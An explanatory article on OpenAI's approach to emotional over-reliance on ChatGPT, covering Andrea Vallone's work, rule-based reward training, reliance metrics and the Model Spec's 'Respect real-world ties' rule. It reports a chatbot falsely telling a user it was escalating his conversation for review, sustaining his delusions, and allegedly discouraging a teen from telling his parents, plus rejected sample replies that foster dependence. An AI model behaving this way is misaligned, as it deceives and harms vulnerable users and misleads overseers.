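# Andrea Vallone on emotional over-reliance on chatbots

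## What did Andrea Vallone say had no precedent, and was she right?

Andrea Vallone is an AI safety researcher who spent three years at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and joined its competitor Anthropic in January 2026. In a LinkedIn post from late 2025, quoted in Field's (2026) Verge article *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*, she said she had spent her last year at OpenAI researching "a question with almost no established precedents": how models should respond to "signs of emotional over-reliance or early indications of mental health distress". OpenAI's documents instead use the term "emotional reliance", meaning a concerning attachment to the chatbot that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

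Her public record on the subject more or less stops there. On 15 January 2026 she posted that she was "eager to continue my research at Anthropic", with a focus on shaping how Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, behaves "in novel contexts", which may or may not include reliance. She appears to have published nothing on it since, so an account of what OpenAI did has to rest on the company's documents rather than her own words.

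Vallone founded OpenAI's model policy team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*, and Field lists GPT-4, the company's reasoning models and GPT-5 among the systems she worked on. She also co-authored three papers on safety training. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, scored a model's answers against short written rules during training. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching a model the text of the safety rules so it can reason about them before answering. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, judged the safety of the model's output instead of the user's request, and OpenAI used their method for GPT-5.

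These papers are about getting a model to follow a rule that somebody has already written, and none of them focuses on emotional reliance. Mu and colleagues assume that "a process of deliberation has occurred between relevant stakeholders", and they call the design of the policies out of scope. The question in Vallone's LinkedIn post is about that design.

The passages on reliance in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models are meant to behave, are company positions and can't be assumed to be Vallone's own. It is unclear whether she helped to write the February 2025 edition, because OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), which announced it, credits no individuals. Dozens of people have contributed text directly to the Model Spec, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

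At Anthropic she works under Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety there had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the alignment team she joined also works on the "ideal persona" for Claude, which sounds fairly close to her old job.

### What a model policy is

A model policy is a set of written rules for how a model should respond in a given kind of situation. Mu and colleagues divide it into a content policy, which sorts users' requests into categories, and a behaviour policy, which assigns each category a type of response. Their paper includes a simplified example, which they stress does not reflect any real policy. In the self-harm category, a user who asks for a story about a character's suicide, or who mentions suicide statistics, gets an ordinary answer. A user who expresses a wish to die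 or asks for methods gets a "soft refusal", in which the model acknowledges the person's emotional state and gives no help with methods.

Each of those categories depends on something the user has said, so someone who talks to the chatbot every evening and has stopped ringing their sister fits none of them.

Governments make laws and courts can enforce them, whereas a company writes its own model policy and can revise it with the next model. A usage policy sets rules for the people who use a model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covers the model's behaviour and leaves "how people should use the API and ChatGPT" to separate usage policies. A content filter is a separate program that checks text and blocks some of it.

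OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a blog post of 26 August, describes how these layers work together. Model policy covers how the model responds when a user writes that they want to hurt themselves, and OpenAI trains it to acknowledge the feeling and point to help. If an answer goes against that training, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) blocks it. If a user seems to be planning to hurt someone else, human reviewers who know the usage policies can ban the account and may refer an imminent threat to the police. OpenAI said at the time that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy.

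Emotional reliance has to be handled mostly through model policy, because there is no forbidden sentence for a filter to catch and a lonely user isn't breaking any usage rule. The team also seems to have made mental health a higher priority over time. An apparently older version of OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager*, a job advertisement for the team, lists misinformation and "health contexts" as areas of focus, while another version lists mental health and teen safety alongside catastrophic risk.

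### Why the question became urgent in 2025

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who had died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI for wrongful death. Raine had used ChatGPT frequently in the months before his death. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis*, the filing alleges that the chatbot advised him on a method and discouraged him from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death in court.

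In its August blog post, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, offer an answer that its training should have prevented. This fault is minor for most uses of a chatbot but matters much more for reliance, because people who rely heavily on a chatbot are likely to have long conversations with it.

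OpenAI also conceded that its first measures had prioritized acute self-harm over other kinds of distress. Its example was a user who has not slept for two nights and cheerfully says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. The company wrote that ChatGPT might treat this as playful and reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity. The user has not asked for anything dangerous or mentioned distress, which is roughly what "early indications" means in practice.

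### The precedents

People were already confiding in computers in the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA. The program could imitate a psychotherapist, largely by turning users' statements back into questions. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges so that she could talk to it alone. He was alarmed by how little it took for people to confide in it. Cheong, Chen and colleagues point out in *Emotional Reliance on AI* that warnings like his have a long history in psychology and media studies. But Weizenbaum concluded that computers should not do a therapist's work at all, which gives no guidance on what a program should reply once people are already confiding in it.

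Clinical ethics offers a closer precedent. Therapists expect some patients to become dependent on them, and good practice is to notice it, discuss it with the patient and work towards ending treatment. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to end treatment when the patient no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit or would come to harm by continuing. The profession therefore has an agreed response to over-reliance, but it depends on a therapist who knows the patient and can judge when treatment should end.

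Crisis lines have the most settled practice, which deals with explicit statements. Counsellors ask directly about suicidal thoughts, then about a plan, the means and the timing, and they call emergency services without the caller's consent only as a last resort. OpenAI borrowed the simplest part, referral, and ChatGPT directs people to 988 in the United States and to Samaritans in the United Kingdom. Even referral took some care. When Mu and colleagues had people rank possible answers about self-harm, some favoured answers with a US hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere.

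Attachment itself had a precedent in the companion app Replika. In February 2023 its maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play, and many users reacted as if their companion had died. Moderators of a user forum posted suicide-prevention resources, and the following month Luka gave existing users the option of the older version. OpenAI could have learned from this. But when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested until it brought the old model back. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had not expected that reaction, according to the introduction to his interview in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*.

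OpenAI had by then described the risk of emotional reliance in its system card for GPT-4o (the safety report that accompanies a model), published in August 2024. Some early testers had used language that suggested a bond with the model; one told it that this was their last day together. The company thought such relationships might benefit lonely people but might also reduce their need for human contact. It promised further study but did not set a rule.

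Smaller developers ran into the same problem. Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe* describes how Luke Whiting and a friend built a chatbot for entertainment, noticed from the messages that a significant number of users were suffering, and shut it down. Shutting down is one response, but it doesn't help a company that plans to keep its chatbot running decide what the chatbot should say.

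### Foreseen, but without an agreed response

Some people did foresee the problem, and Vallone did not say otherwise. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in the spring of 2024, told the New York Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Gizmodo repeats the remark without saying who foresaw what, or when, so on its own it is one former employee's recollection. But OpenAI's own system card for GPT-4o also suggests that the harm was foreseen.

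Vallone made the narrower claim that there were almost no established precedents. An established precedent is a response that people in the field already accept and that a newcomer can copy. People can know about a risk for decades without having such a response. Read this way, her claim mostly holds, and "almost" allows for what crisis lines and therapists had worked out.

OpenAI's conduct in this period fits that reading. *AI craziness mitigation efforts* quotes Jason Wolfe of OpenAI announcing a new section of the Model Spec on keeping users connected to the wider world and avoiding emotional reliance. The section arrived in October 2025, fourteen months after the system card. Noticing trouble was also easier than deciding what to do about it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, went through more than a million words of conversation in which ChatGPT spent nearly a month encouraging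 Allan Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag the chatbot's messages to Brooks. When Brooks tried to alert the company through the chatbot, it told him that it was escalating the conversation for internal review, which Adler says was false.

The older practices offer the least guidance when signs are early and ambiguous. A crisis counsellor starts from a call for help, whereas reliance builds up over weeks of unremarkable messages. Clinicians have not settled where it becomes a disorder, so companies in 2025 had no clinical threshold to copy. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* notes that formal diagnostic criteria do not yet exist, and cites a study of adolescents in which the share showing signs of reliance on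 AI companions rose from 17 percent at baseline to 24 percent at follow-up.

The independent evaluator Transluce found a similar gap between clear and unclear cases. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of AI models. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut material, such as role-play and creative writing about suicide.

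A chatbot is also available at any hour, and nothing in its design corresponds to the end of a therapy session or crisis call. A therapy session lasts about an hour, and the patient spends most of the week with other people or alone. In 2025, ChatGPT's nearest equivalent to an ending was a suggestion to take a break during very long sessions.

A therapist can also treat two patients differently. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had historically specified "a single ideal model behavior" for all users, and had begun adding protections for under-18s as ChatGPT grew. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and a rule that suits 999 in every 1,000 fails 100,000 out of every 100 million. The chatbot can miss someone who is withdrawing from their family if the rule is too loose, or lecture a widower who wanted to talk about his wife if it is too strict.

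The model also has little information about the person. OpenAI concedes that the assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation", since it can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction. It has no colleague to consult, and nobody has put the user in its care. Having a therapist does not necessarily solve the problem, because a user may keep from the therapist what they tell the chatbot. Chatterjee (2026), in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, reports on Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29 after confiding suicidal thoughts to the chatbot and keeping them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. Professional practice assumes that a disclosure like hers reaches someone with a duty to act on it.

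The provider's commercial interest is the gap that good rules can do least to close. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its aim "isn't to hold people's attention" and that it did not measure success by time spent. Two months later, according to New York Times reporting that Gizmodo summarises, Turley told employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. The two aims are compatible in principle, since someone can use a chatbot daily without depending on it. But the company that decides how much attachment is too much also gains when people return. Therapists in private practice face a similar conflict, because they earn more from a patient who never leaves, but they have rules about ending treatment and a licensing board to enforce them. Chatbot makers had no such board. Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness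 app?* (2025) describes a June 2025 paper in which faculty at Harvard's business and law schools argued that AI wellness apps can foster emotional dependence and deserve far more scrutiny than regulators were giving them.

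## What did OpenAI count as unhealthy reliance, and how did it measure it?

OpenAI published its fullest account of emotional reliance, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, on 27 October 2025, a few months before Vallone joined Anthropic. It covers conversations that suggest psychosis or mania, conversations about suicide and self-harm, and conversations in which a user seems too attached to the chatbot. It lists OpenAI as its only author.

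### Where OpenAI drew the line

OpenAI distinguishes "healthy engagement" from "concerning patterns of use". Its one example of a concerning pattern is a user who seems to be attached to the model alone, "at the expense of" relationships, well-being or obligations. The distinction depends on whether the use harms the user. Someone who chats for three hours a day but holds down a job and sees friends at weekends would probably count as healthy, while someone who chats for half an hour a night and has dropped every friend because the chatbot is easier company probably would not.

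OpenAI gives no number of hours or messages above which use becomes unhealthy. That seems sensible, since three hours of use can do one person serious harm and another none. But deciding what counts as unhealthy then requires judgement, and OpenAI has not published the detailed guide it uses for this. The guide, which OpenAI calls a taxonomy, covers one kind of sensitive conversation and describes its signs and the desired and undesired responses. Without it, an outsider can't tell whether saying good night to ChatGPT counts as a sign, or how many signs make reliance unhealthy.

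Applying the words "at the expense of" also requires some knowledge of what the person's life would be like without the chatbot. A housebound man with no visitors may be exclusively attached to ChatGPT without having lost any relationships to it, so it is unclear whether his reliance would count as unhealthy.

One published example gives some idea of how the model should respond under the taxonomy. A user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The model thanks them, says it is there to add to what people give them, not replace it, and points out that real people can surprise and challenge them. It also offers to be there "anytime" and closes by asking what makes these conversations feel easier, both of which make it easy to keep chatting.

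### From a written rule to a trained model

OpenAI says it used the same five-step process for all three kinds of conversation. It maps the types of potential harm, then measures them with tests, data from real conversations and user research. Outside experts in mental health and safety review the definitions and policies. OpenAI then changes the model through post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into an assistant with particular behaviour. It also changes the product, for example by adding reminders to take breaks. Lastly, it measures again and adjusts whatever has not worked.

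More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners took part in the expert review over several months. They came from a network of nearly 300 clinicians that OpenAI had assembled. Some wrote ideal responses for the model to learn from, while others rated its answers or commented on the general approach.

OpenAI does not explain in the October report how post-training taught the model the taxonomy. A 2024 paper by Mu and colleagues, including Vallone, shows one way to do this, using rule-based rewards. During reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and receives a score for each, called the reward signal. Training on these scores makes the model produce high-scoring kinds of answer more often. The scores normally come from a reward model, a separate model trained on people's rankings of answers. Mu and colleagues added a second score that comes directly from the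 written policy.

They first broke the policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". They did this because language models are more accurate when they check one specific thing than when they have to apply a long policy all at once. A grader model then reads the conversation and the answer and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The total reward is:

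R(p, c) = R₀(p, c) + w₁φ₁(p, c) + w₂φ₂(p, c) + … + wₙφₙ(p, c)

Here p is the prompt, c is the model's answer and R₀ is the ordinary reward. Each φ is a feature of the answer, usually the probability that one proposition about it is true, and each w is the weight on that feature. To use invented numbers, if the grader assigns a 90 percent probability to an answer being judgmental and the weight is −2, the answer loses 1.8 points.

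To set the weights, the researchers generated four answers to a request that the model should refuse: a perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one with the forbidden content. They then fitted the weights so that a better answer outscored a worse one by a margin, using the loss max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better)) for each pair. The fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. People had to label only 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

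The main result was a better balance between safety and usefulness. In a human evaluation, the model avoided unsafe content 97.3 percent of the time and answered 97.0 percent of harmless requests, for a combined F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) of 97.1. A model trained on human safety rankings never produced unsafe content but refused about 15 percent of harmless requests, and scored 91.7. A model trained without safety data scored 95.8, only 1.3 points lower than the main model. The difference was much larger on unsafe prompts from a public collection of real conversations, where the share of safe answers rose from 69 to 96 percent.

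Mu and colleagues found it harder to train the model to give the empathetic "soft refusal" that the rules prescribed for self-harm requests than to give a flat refusal. The model gave soft refusals poorly with the default settings, but improved when they increased the prompts calling for soft refusals from about a quarter as many as the harmless prompts to roughly as many. The headline score of 97.1 does not cover soft refusals, because the human evaluation consisted of 283 requests that the model should answer and 70 that it should flatly refuse.

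The paper's four content areas were erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. OpenAI has not stated whether it used rule-based rewards for emotional reliance in 2025. A proposition such as "the answer presents the model as a substitute for friends" would fit the format well enough. The user's dependence is harder to grade, because a grader given only one conversation cannot detect dependence that has built up over months.

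### How many people does it affect?

OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of the users active in a given week, and 0.03 percent of messages, show "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment" to ChatGPT. More than one billion people were using ChatGPT each week by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The same rate would now mean about 1.5 million people, although the rate may well have changed. In the October report, OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and some people are in both groups.

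Heightened attachment is broader than attachment at the expense of a person's relationships or obligations, so the 0.15 percent may include people whose attachment does them no harm. The figure also misses anyone whose reliance never shows in what they type.

The two percentages together suggest that the signs are intermittent. If the users who show them send at least as many messages as the average user, no more than a fifth of their messages (0.03 divided by 0.15) show heightened attachment. The rest presumably look like anyone else's, so a system that checked one of their messages at random would usually find no sign of it.

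Rarity also makes the counting harder. Suppose, for illustration, that 150 of 100,000 users are over-attached, and that a detector catches 90 percent of them (its recall) and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 135 true cases and about 999 false ones, so only about 12 percent of its flags are right. Counting the flags would put the share of over-attached users at 1.1 percent, more than seven times the true figure. If the false-positive rate fell to 0.1 percent and recall stayed the same, 57 percent of the flags would be right, but a stricter detector usually misses more real cases.

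OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off in a footnote, where it compares the task to testing for a rare disease and accepts some false positives in return for useful recall. It gives no error rates for its own system, but it warns that small differences in method can change the numbers significantly and that its estimates may "change materially". The 0.15 percent is therefore best read as a rough order of magnitude.

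### The results of October 2025

Because such conversations are so rare in live traffic, OpenAI also runs offline evaluations, which are tests on a fixed set of deliberately difficult conversations. It published the exact scores in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), on the same day as the main report. The updated GPT-5, which went live on 3 October, did better on all three of the company's measures of emotional reliance:

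| Result for the October GPT-5 | Compared with | Conversations | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 80% fewer responses that fell short | GPT-5 of 15 August 2025 | Live traffic | Full compliance with the taxonomy |
| 42% fewer undesired answers | GPT-4o | Challenging conversations (507 responses) | Clinicians' judgement |
| Score of 0.976, up from 0.507 | GPT-5 of 15 August 2025 | Offline evaluation | No output that OpenAI's policy disallows, according to a grader model |

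These figures cannot be averaged or compounded. The clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o, an older model, so their 42 percent does not measure the change from the August GPT-5. The other two results share a baseline but come from different conversations and apply different standards. The failure rate fell 95 percent on the offline evaluation, from 49.3 to 2.4 percent, and about 80 percent in live traffic. The live traffic result may also reflect changes to the product, since ChatGPT had begun to send some sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

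The 80 percent reduction is the hardest figure to interpret. OpenAI does not give the rate of bad responses before or after the update, and a fall from 50 percent to 10 percent would matter far more to these users than a fall from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. It is also unclear whether the rate is a share of all messages or only of those that suggest reliance. If it is a share of all messages, it could fall partly because attached users wrote less.

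In seven weeks, the offline score for emotional reliance rose 47 points, from the second-lowest of the 13 scores in the addendum to the highest. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, and almost any new model will do better on questions chosen because the old one got them wrong. This will have contributed to the rise but probably doesn't explain all of it. It is also somewhat unclear what the score measures. The main report gives what appears to be the same result, as 50 and 97 percent, and describes it as compliance with desired behaviour. The addendum describes a check for disallowed output, which is an easier standard because a bland and useless reply could pass it.

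On 26 August 2025, before the new test existed, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 showed "meaningful improvements" in avoiding unhealthy levels of emotional reliance. It published no score with the claim. When the company later ran the test on the August model, the model failed about half the cases. GPT-5 could still have been an improvement, since GPT-4o might have done even worse.

The clinicians provide the only judgement in the table that doesn't rest on OpenAI's own policy. Across the three kinds of conversation, they agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a response was desirable. OpenAI calls this "fair", but two people who each approved half the responses at random would agree 50 percent of the time. The clinicians' disagreement also limits what the 0.976 shows, because the grader model checks answers against a policy, and two clinicians would disagree about whether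 perhaps a quarter of those answers were good.

All three measures assess the model's replies. A reply can comply with the policy and urge the user to call a friend, but the user may still not call. Finding out how users fare requires a different kind of study, one that follows them.

### The scores since then

OpenAI made emotional reliance part of its standard safety testing for new models. In the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (12 November 2025), it reported that both models in the next release did slightly worse than their predecessors on the offline evaluation. GPT-5.1 Instant still did better than the August GPT-5. OpenAI had designed GPT-5.1 Instant to be more conversational than the earlier chat model, which may or may not be related to its decline.

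OpenAI also compared the models in live use by giving different versions to different users. GPT-5.1 Instant again looked worse than its predecessor, though with low statistical confidence. GPT-5.1 Thinking looked better, with high confidence, so its live and offline results conflicted. OpenAI's description of the offline test suggests a reason, because the test conversations are typically very long and already contain bad replies from older models. A model could be worse at recovering from those replies and still give fewer bad replies of its own. OpenAI released both models and promised to investigate. A month later it announced that GPT-5.2 had scored higher than earlier versions on emotional reliance, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*.

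By August 2026 OpenAI had added a more demanding test, in which the model talks to a simulated user who reacts to what it writes, and a grader checks every reply. In the standard evaluations, the grader checks only the final reply in a fixed conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card of 6 August, reports emotional reliance scores of 0.961 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.965 for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. The model they replaced, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, had scored 0.989. OpenAI considered Sol largely comparable to the older model on these tests, with a statistically significant drop only on self-harm, and saw no increase in undesirable responses in live experiments.

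These scores apply to single replies, so small differences add up over a long conversation. If failures were independent, a model with a score of 0.961 would complete 20 replies without a violation about 45 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for a model with a score of 0.989. Real failures probably cluster in a few conversations, so more conversations would have no violations than these percentages suggest. The simulated users are also deliberately difficult, so neither figure describes an ordinary chat.

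The same card has separate scores for users under 18, for whom OpenAI sets a stricter threshold on emotional reliance. Sol scored 0.921 and Luna 0.927, compared with 0.937 for the June model, and OpenAI found no statistically significant difference.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in both the simulated conversations about emotional reliance and the tests for under-18s. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed later that month and showed no statistically significant change from their predecessors in the simulated conversations. The Astra card also says that the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. This rule about the model's conduct is easier to check than the 2025 definition, because a grader can find encouragement in the text of a reply,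 while harm to someone's friendships mostly doesn't appear there.

The scores of 0.976 in October 2025 and 0.961 in August 2026 come from different tests, so the lower score does not show a decline. OpenAI also warns in the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra cards that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. Only models within a single table can be ranked against each other. The same caution applies to later cards, up to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) of 17 November.

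OpenAI has broadened its testing beyond crises. In September 2026 it released MentalHealthBench, an open benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed experts, and acknowledged that most evaluations in this area had focused on emergencies. The benchmark also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships, which may make it better suited to emotional reliance, since a person can depend heavily on a chatbot without ever being in an emergency. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update from OpenAI, includes the benchmark alongside simulated conversations. Outside testing has also concentrated on crises. Transluce's large evaluation in August 2026 used simulated users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic, so it offers little check on OpenAI's reliance scores. OpenAI wrote the policy, chose the cases and ran the grader for those scores.

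## Should a chatbot steer people towards other people?

OpenAI's reliance scores show how well a model follows the company's policy, so a model could score perfectly even if the policy were bad. The central rule is in "Respect real-world ties", a short section OpenAI added to its public Model Spec on 27 October 2025. OpenAI accepts that a user "may perceive the assistant as a type of companion" and does not ask the model to talk them out of it. But the model should support the user's connection to the wider world, and it may not engage in any relationship that undermines their "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions".

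Someone may lose the ability to talk to people but still want company, or keep the ability but no longer want to use it. The rule covers both cases, so it applies even to a user who is content with the chatbot alone.

### A rule that users cannot switch off

Every instruction in the Model Spec has a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. From highest to lowest, the levels are root, system (OpenAI's own messages to the model), developer (companies that build products on OpenAI's models), user and guideline. "Respect real-world ties" is a root rule, so neither a user nor a company that builds a companion app can override it. OpenAI's system messages can't override it either, so OpenAI would have to rewrite the Model Spec to change it. Root had become a separate level only the month before, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Until then, the top level had the same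 authority as system messages.

The root level is an unusual place for a rule about friendship. OpenAI mostly uses root rules to prevent catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and law-breaking, and it puts as many instructions as it can at the guideline level, partly to avoid being paternalistic. The rule against lying is only a user-level default, so a user can explicitly tell ChatGPT to lie to them, but they can't tell it to become a companion that replaces their friends. OpenAI gives no reason in the section for making the friendship rule a root rule.

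The rule still appears to be in force. OpenAI updated the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly to add and clarify principles for teenagers. Its notes on those updates list no change to this section, although both mention small edits in unspecified places. The GPT-6 Astra system card of September 2026 also repeats the main prohibition for users of all ages.

### What the examples ask of the model

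OpenAI illustrates the section with four short conversations, each with an approved answer and a rejected one.

In one example, a user asks whether it is okay that they are developing romantic feelings for the model. The approved answer calls the closeness natural and says the feelings are fine if they don't affect the user's real-life relationships or make them withdraw from what matters. In the rejected answer, the model claims to feel a special connection too and tells the user not to worry about other people, because "I see you like they never could". The approved answer leaves the user to judge whether they are withdrawing, which a withdrawn person may do badly. It also doesn't mention that the model can't return the feelings.

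Another user feels like giving up on their friends, who never understand them. In the approved answer, the chatbot says a short break can be fine but warns that talking to nobody may leave the user lonelier, and suggests telling the friends how they feel or finding someone else they trust. In the rejected answer, it agrees that people let you down and invites the user to focus on "what you already have here with me". Connection is the deciding factor in this case, the only one of the four in which the chatbot argues against what the user is inclined to do.

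When a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, OpenAI prioritises the user's autonomy. The approved answer leaves the decision to the user and asks when their feelings began to change. The rejected answer tells them to leave, claiming that merely asking the question means the relationship is over. OpenAI also doesn't ask the model to argue for staying, as a rule that simply maximised human contact would.

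The last user says they are feeling a little lonely tonight. In the rejected answer, the model says it wishes it could hold them and that talking to them makes it happy. This answer fails because the model may be warm but may not escalate the closeness. The approved answer offers to talk about what is on their mind or about something else, and asks what would help most. It does not suggest calling a friend, so even a user who says they are lonely can have the chatbot's company without being advised to seek out other people.

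The sample reply in OpenAI's report of the same day steers the user much more. The model tells the user who likes talking to AIs more than to real people that "you deserve connection with others too". The user has only stated a preference, without mentioning loneliness or asking for advice. The model argues with that preference before asking the reason for it in the last sentence.

### The argument over steering

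In a section called "Don't have an agenda", a few lines after the one on real-world ties, OpenAI says the model must never steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own, and counts "selective emphasis" as a form of steering. The model should support the user's explorations "without attempting to influence or constrain their conclusions". The reply to the user who prefers AIs looks a lot like steering by that standard, because it lists several advantages of people and none of the reasons someone might find them exhausting.

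OpenAI could answer that the agenda is its own, not the model's, and that it has published the agenda for anyone to read and object to. That answers the charge of hidden manipulation, but the user still receives advice they did not ask for, based on somebody else's view of a good life. OpenAI is wary of such advice elsewhere. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, it considers a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company and rejects an answer that first raises ethical questions. A user's preference for chatbots over people is surely no more OpenAI's business than a plan to sell cigarettes.

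The best argument for encouraging human contact is that it protects the user's ability to choose later. Friendships take years to build, and they lapse if nobody keeps in touch. Someone who spends a winter talking only to ChatGPT may find that they have few friends left to go back to, although they never decided to give them up. An unwanted suggestion to call someone is only briefly irritating. If the model can't detect which users are losing touch with their friends, it may be better to irritate several people than to let one of them become isolated.

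Isolation is also hard to notice in yourself, because each decision to stay in for the evening seems reasonable on its own. A friend would normally point it out, but an isolated person has fewer friends to do so and may tell only the chatbot.

A chatbot that doesn't encourage contact with other people isn't neutral, since it is always available and rarely difficult. The Decoder reports that a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. A company that sees its market that way could use a rule telling its chatbot to encourage those interactions. The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the heaviest users in a study by OpenAI and MIT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. However, people who are already struggling may simply use ChatGPT more.

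Joanne Jang, who led model behaviour and policy at OpenAI, made a related argument about society as a whole in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* (2025). Jang wrote that a chatbot's steady, non-judgmental attention meets real needs, but that if millions of people turn to infinitely patient systems for listening and comfort, they may come to expect something different from each other. On this view, the choice is not only the user's concern, because it also affects the friends who no longer hear from them.

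Jang's remedy mostly concerned how the model presents itself. She separated whether a model is conscious, which she thought science could not resolve without clear tests, from how conscious it seems to users. Researchers can study the second, and OpenAI can influence it in post-training through the tone and examples it rewards. She wanted the default personality to be warm "without seeking to form emotional bonds with the user". It could say "I'm doing well" when someone asks how it is, because that is small talk. She did not want it to have a fictional backstory, romantic interests or a fear of death, which she thought would invite unhealthy dependence.

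A chatbot that doesn't pretend to love someone still leaves them free to spend every evening with it, so this approach is easier to reconcile with their autonomy than telling them to see their friends.

Some of Jang's readers still found it disrespectful. One, signing as Starling, commented under the essay that users like Starling were not confused about these relationships and were "consciously participating in them" as adults. Starling also argued that if the model is capable of meaningful interaction, OpenAI should trust that interaction to unfold, and if it is only mathematics, there is nothing to interfere with. The second half of this argument fails, because a slot machine has no inner life and can still ruin a gambler. The complaint about respect is harder to dismiss. Another reader told OpenAI that it had no right to "decide what my state of health is", and an unprompted reminder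 to see people does imply such a judgement.

In TechRadar's *OpenAI's high-minded approach to AI-human relationships ignores reality*, Eric Hal Schwartz criticised Jang from the opposite side, finding her essay too detached for a problem that already existed. He wanted ChatGPT to detect dependency and, when someone talks to it for hours a day as if to a partner, gently warn them and suggest a break. He would allow romantic role-play but require the chatbot to remind people during it that they are talking to a bot. Jang thought such reminders get "old and distracting". She also observed that people who are certain AI isn't conscious can still form deep attachments to it. If so, many attached users don't hold the mistaken belief that the reminders are meant to correct.

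The case against steering is strongest for people whose human contacts are absent or harmful. "Talk to someone you trust" is useless to a man who has outlived his friends, and it may be dangerous for a woman if the person she turns to is a husband who reads her messages. The model usually can't distinguish these users from someone who is just tired of their flatmates. OpenAI's approved answer about the friends allows for this a little by suggesting someone else if the friends aren't suitable, but it still assumes that the user has someone else.

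Redirection can also feel like a brush-off. OpenAI recognises this in the Model Spec's guidance on mental health, which gives the example of a user who says they might kill themself. One reply begins "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one", and OpenAI marks it as a violation even though it goes on to give a hotline. The approved reply also gives a hotline, but only after acknowledging the user's pain and suggesting they talk to someone they trust. The replies differ mostly in order and tone, which are easy to get wrong. The clinicians who rated OpenAI's answers in 2025 disagreed about many of them, and OpenAI did not publish their reasons, so we can't tell from their ratings whether the model redirects people too readily.

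On balance, the prohibition in OpenAI's rule is much easier to defend than the encouragement. Users lose very little when the model declines to call itself irreplaceable, and no adult needs the freedom to have a company's product disparage their friends, so the prohibition can reasonably be a root rule. The encouragement depends on facts about the user's life that the model seldom has, which is a reason to make it lighter and easier to refuse. The rule doesn't directly address a user who writes, "Please stop telling me to see people," but the example of the lonely user suggests that the model could comply, since the approved answer in that example contains no such advice.

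It would also help if the model asked questions before giving advice. If it had first asked the user who prefers AIs why people are harder to talk to, it might have learned that the user is shy, or that someone at home hits them. Those situations call for very different replies.

### Why teenagers get stricter rules

Most objections to steering assume an adult who has had a chance to find out what they want from other people. A 14-year-old is still finding out, and learns partly through awkward conversations that a chatbot makes easy to avoid. The argument about protecting later choices is therefore stronger for teenagers, because they could fail to acquire the skills at all. The argument from autonomy is also weaker for them, since parents and teachers already make many of their decisions.

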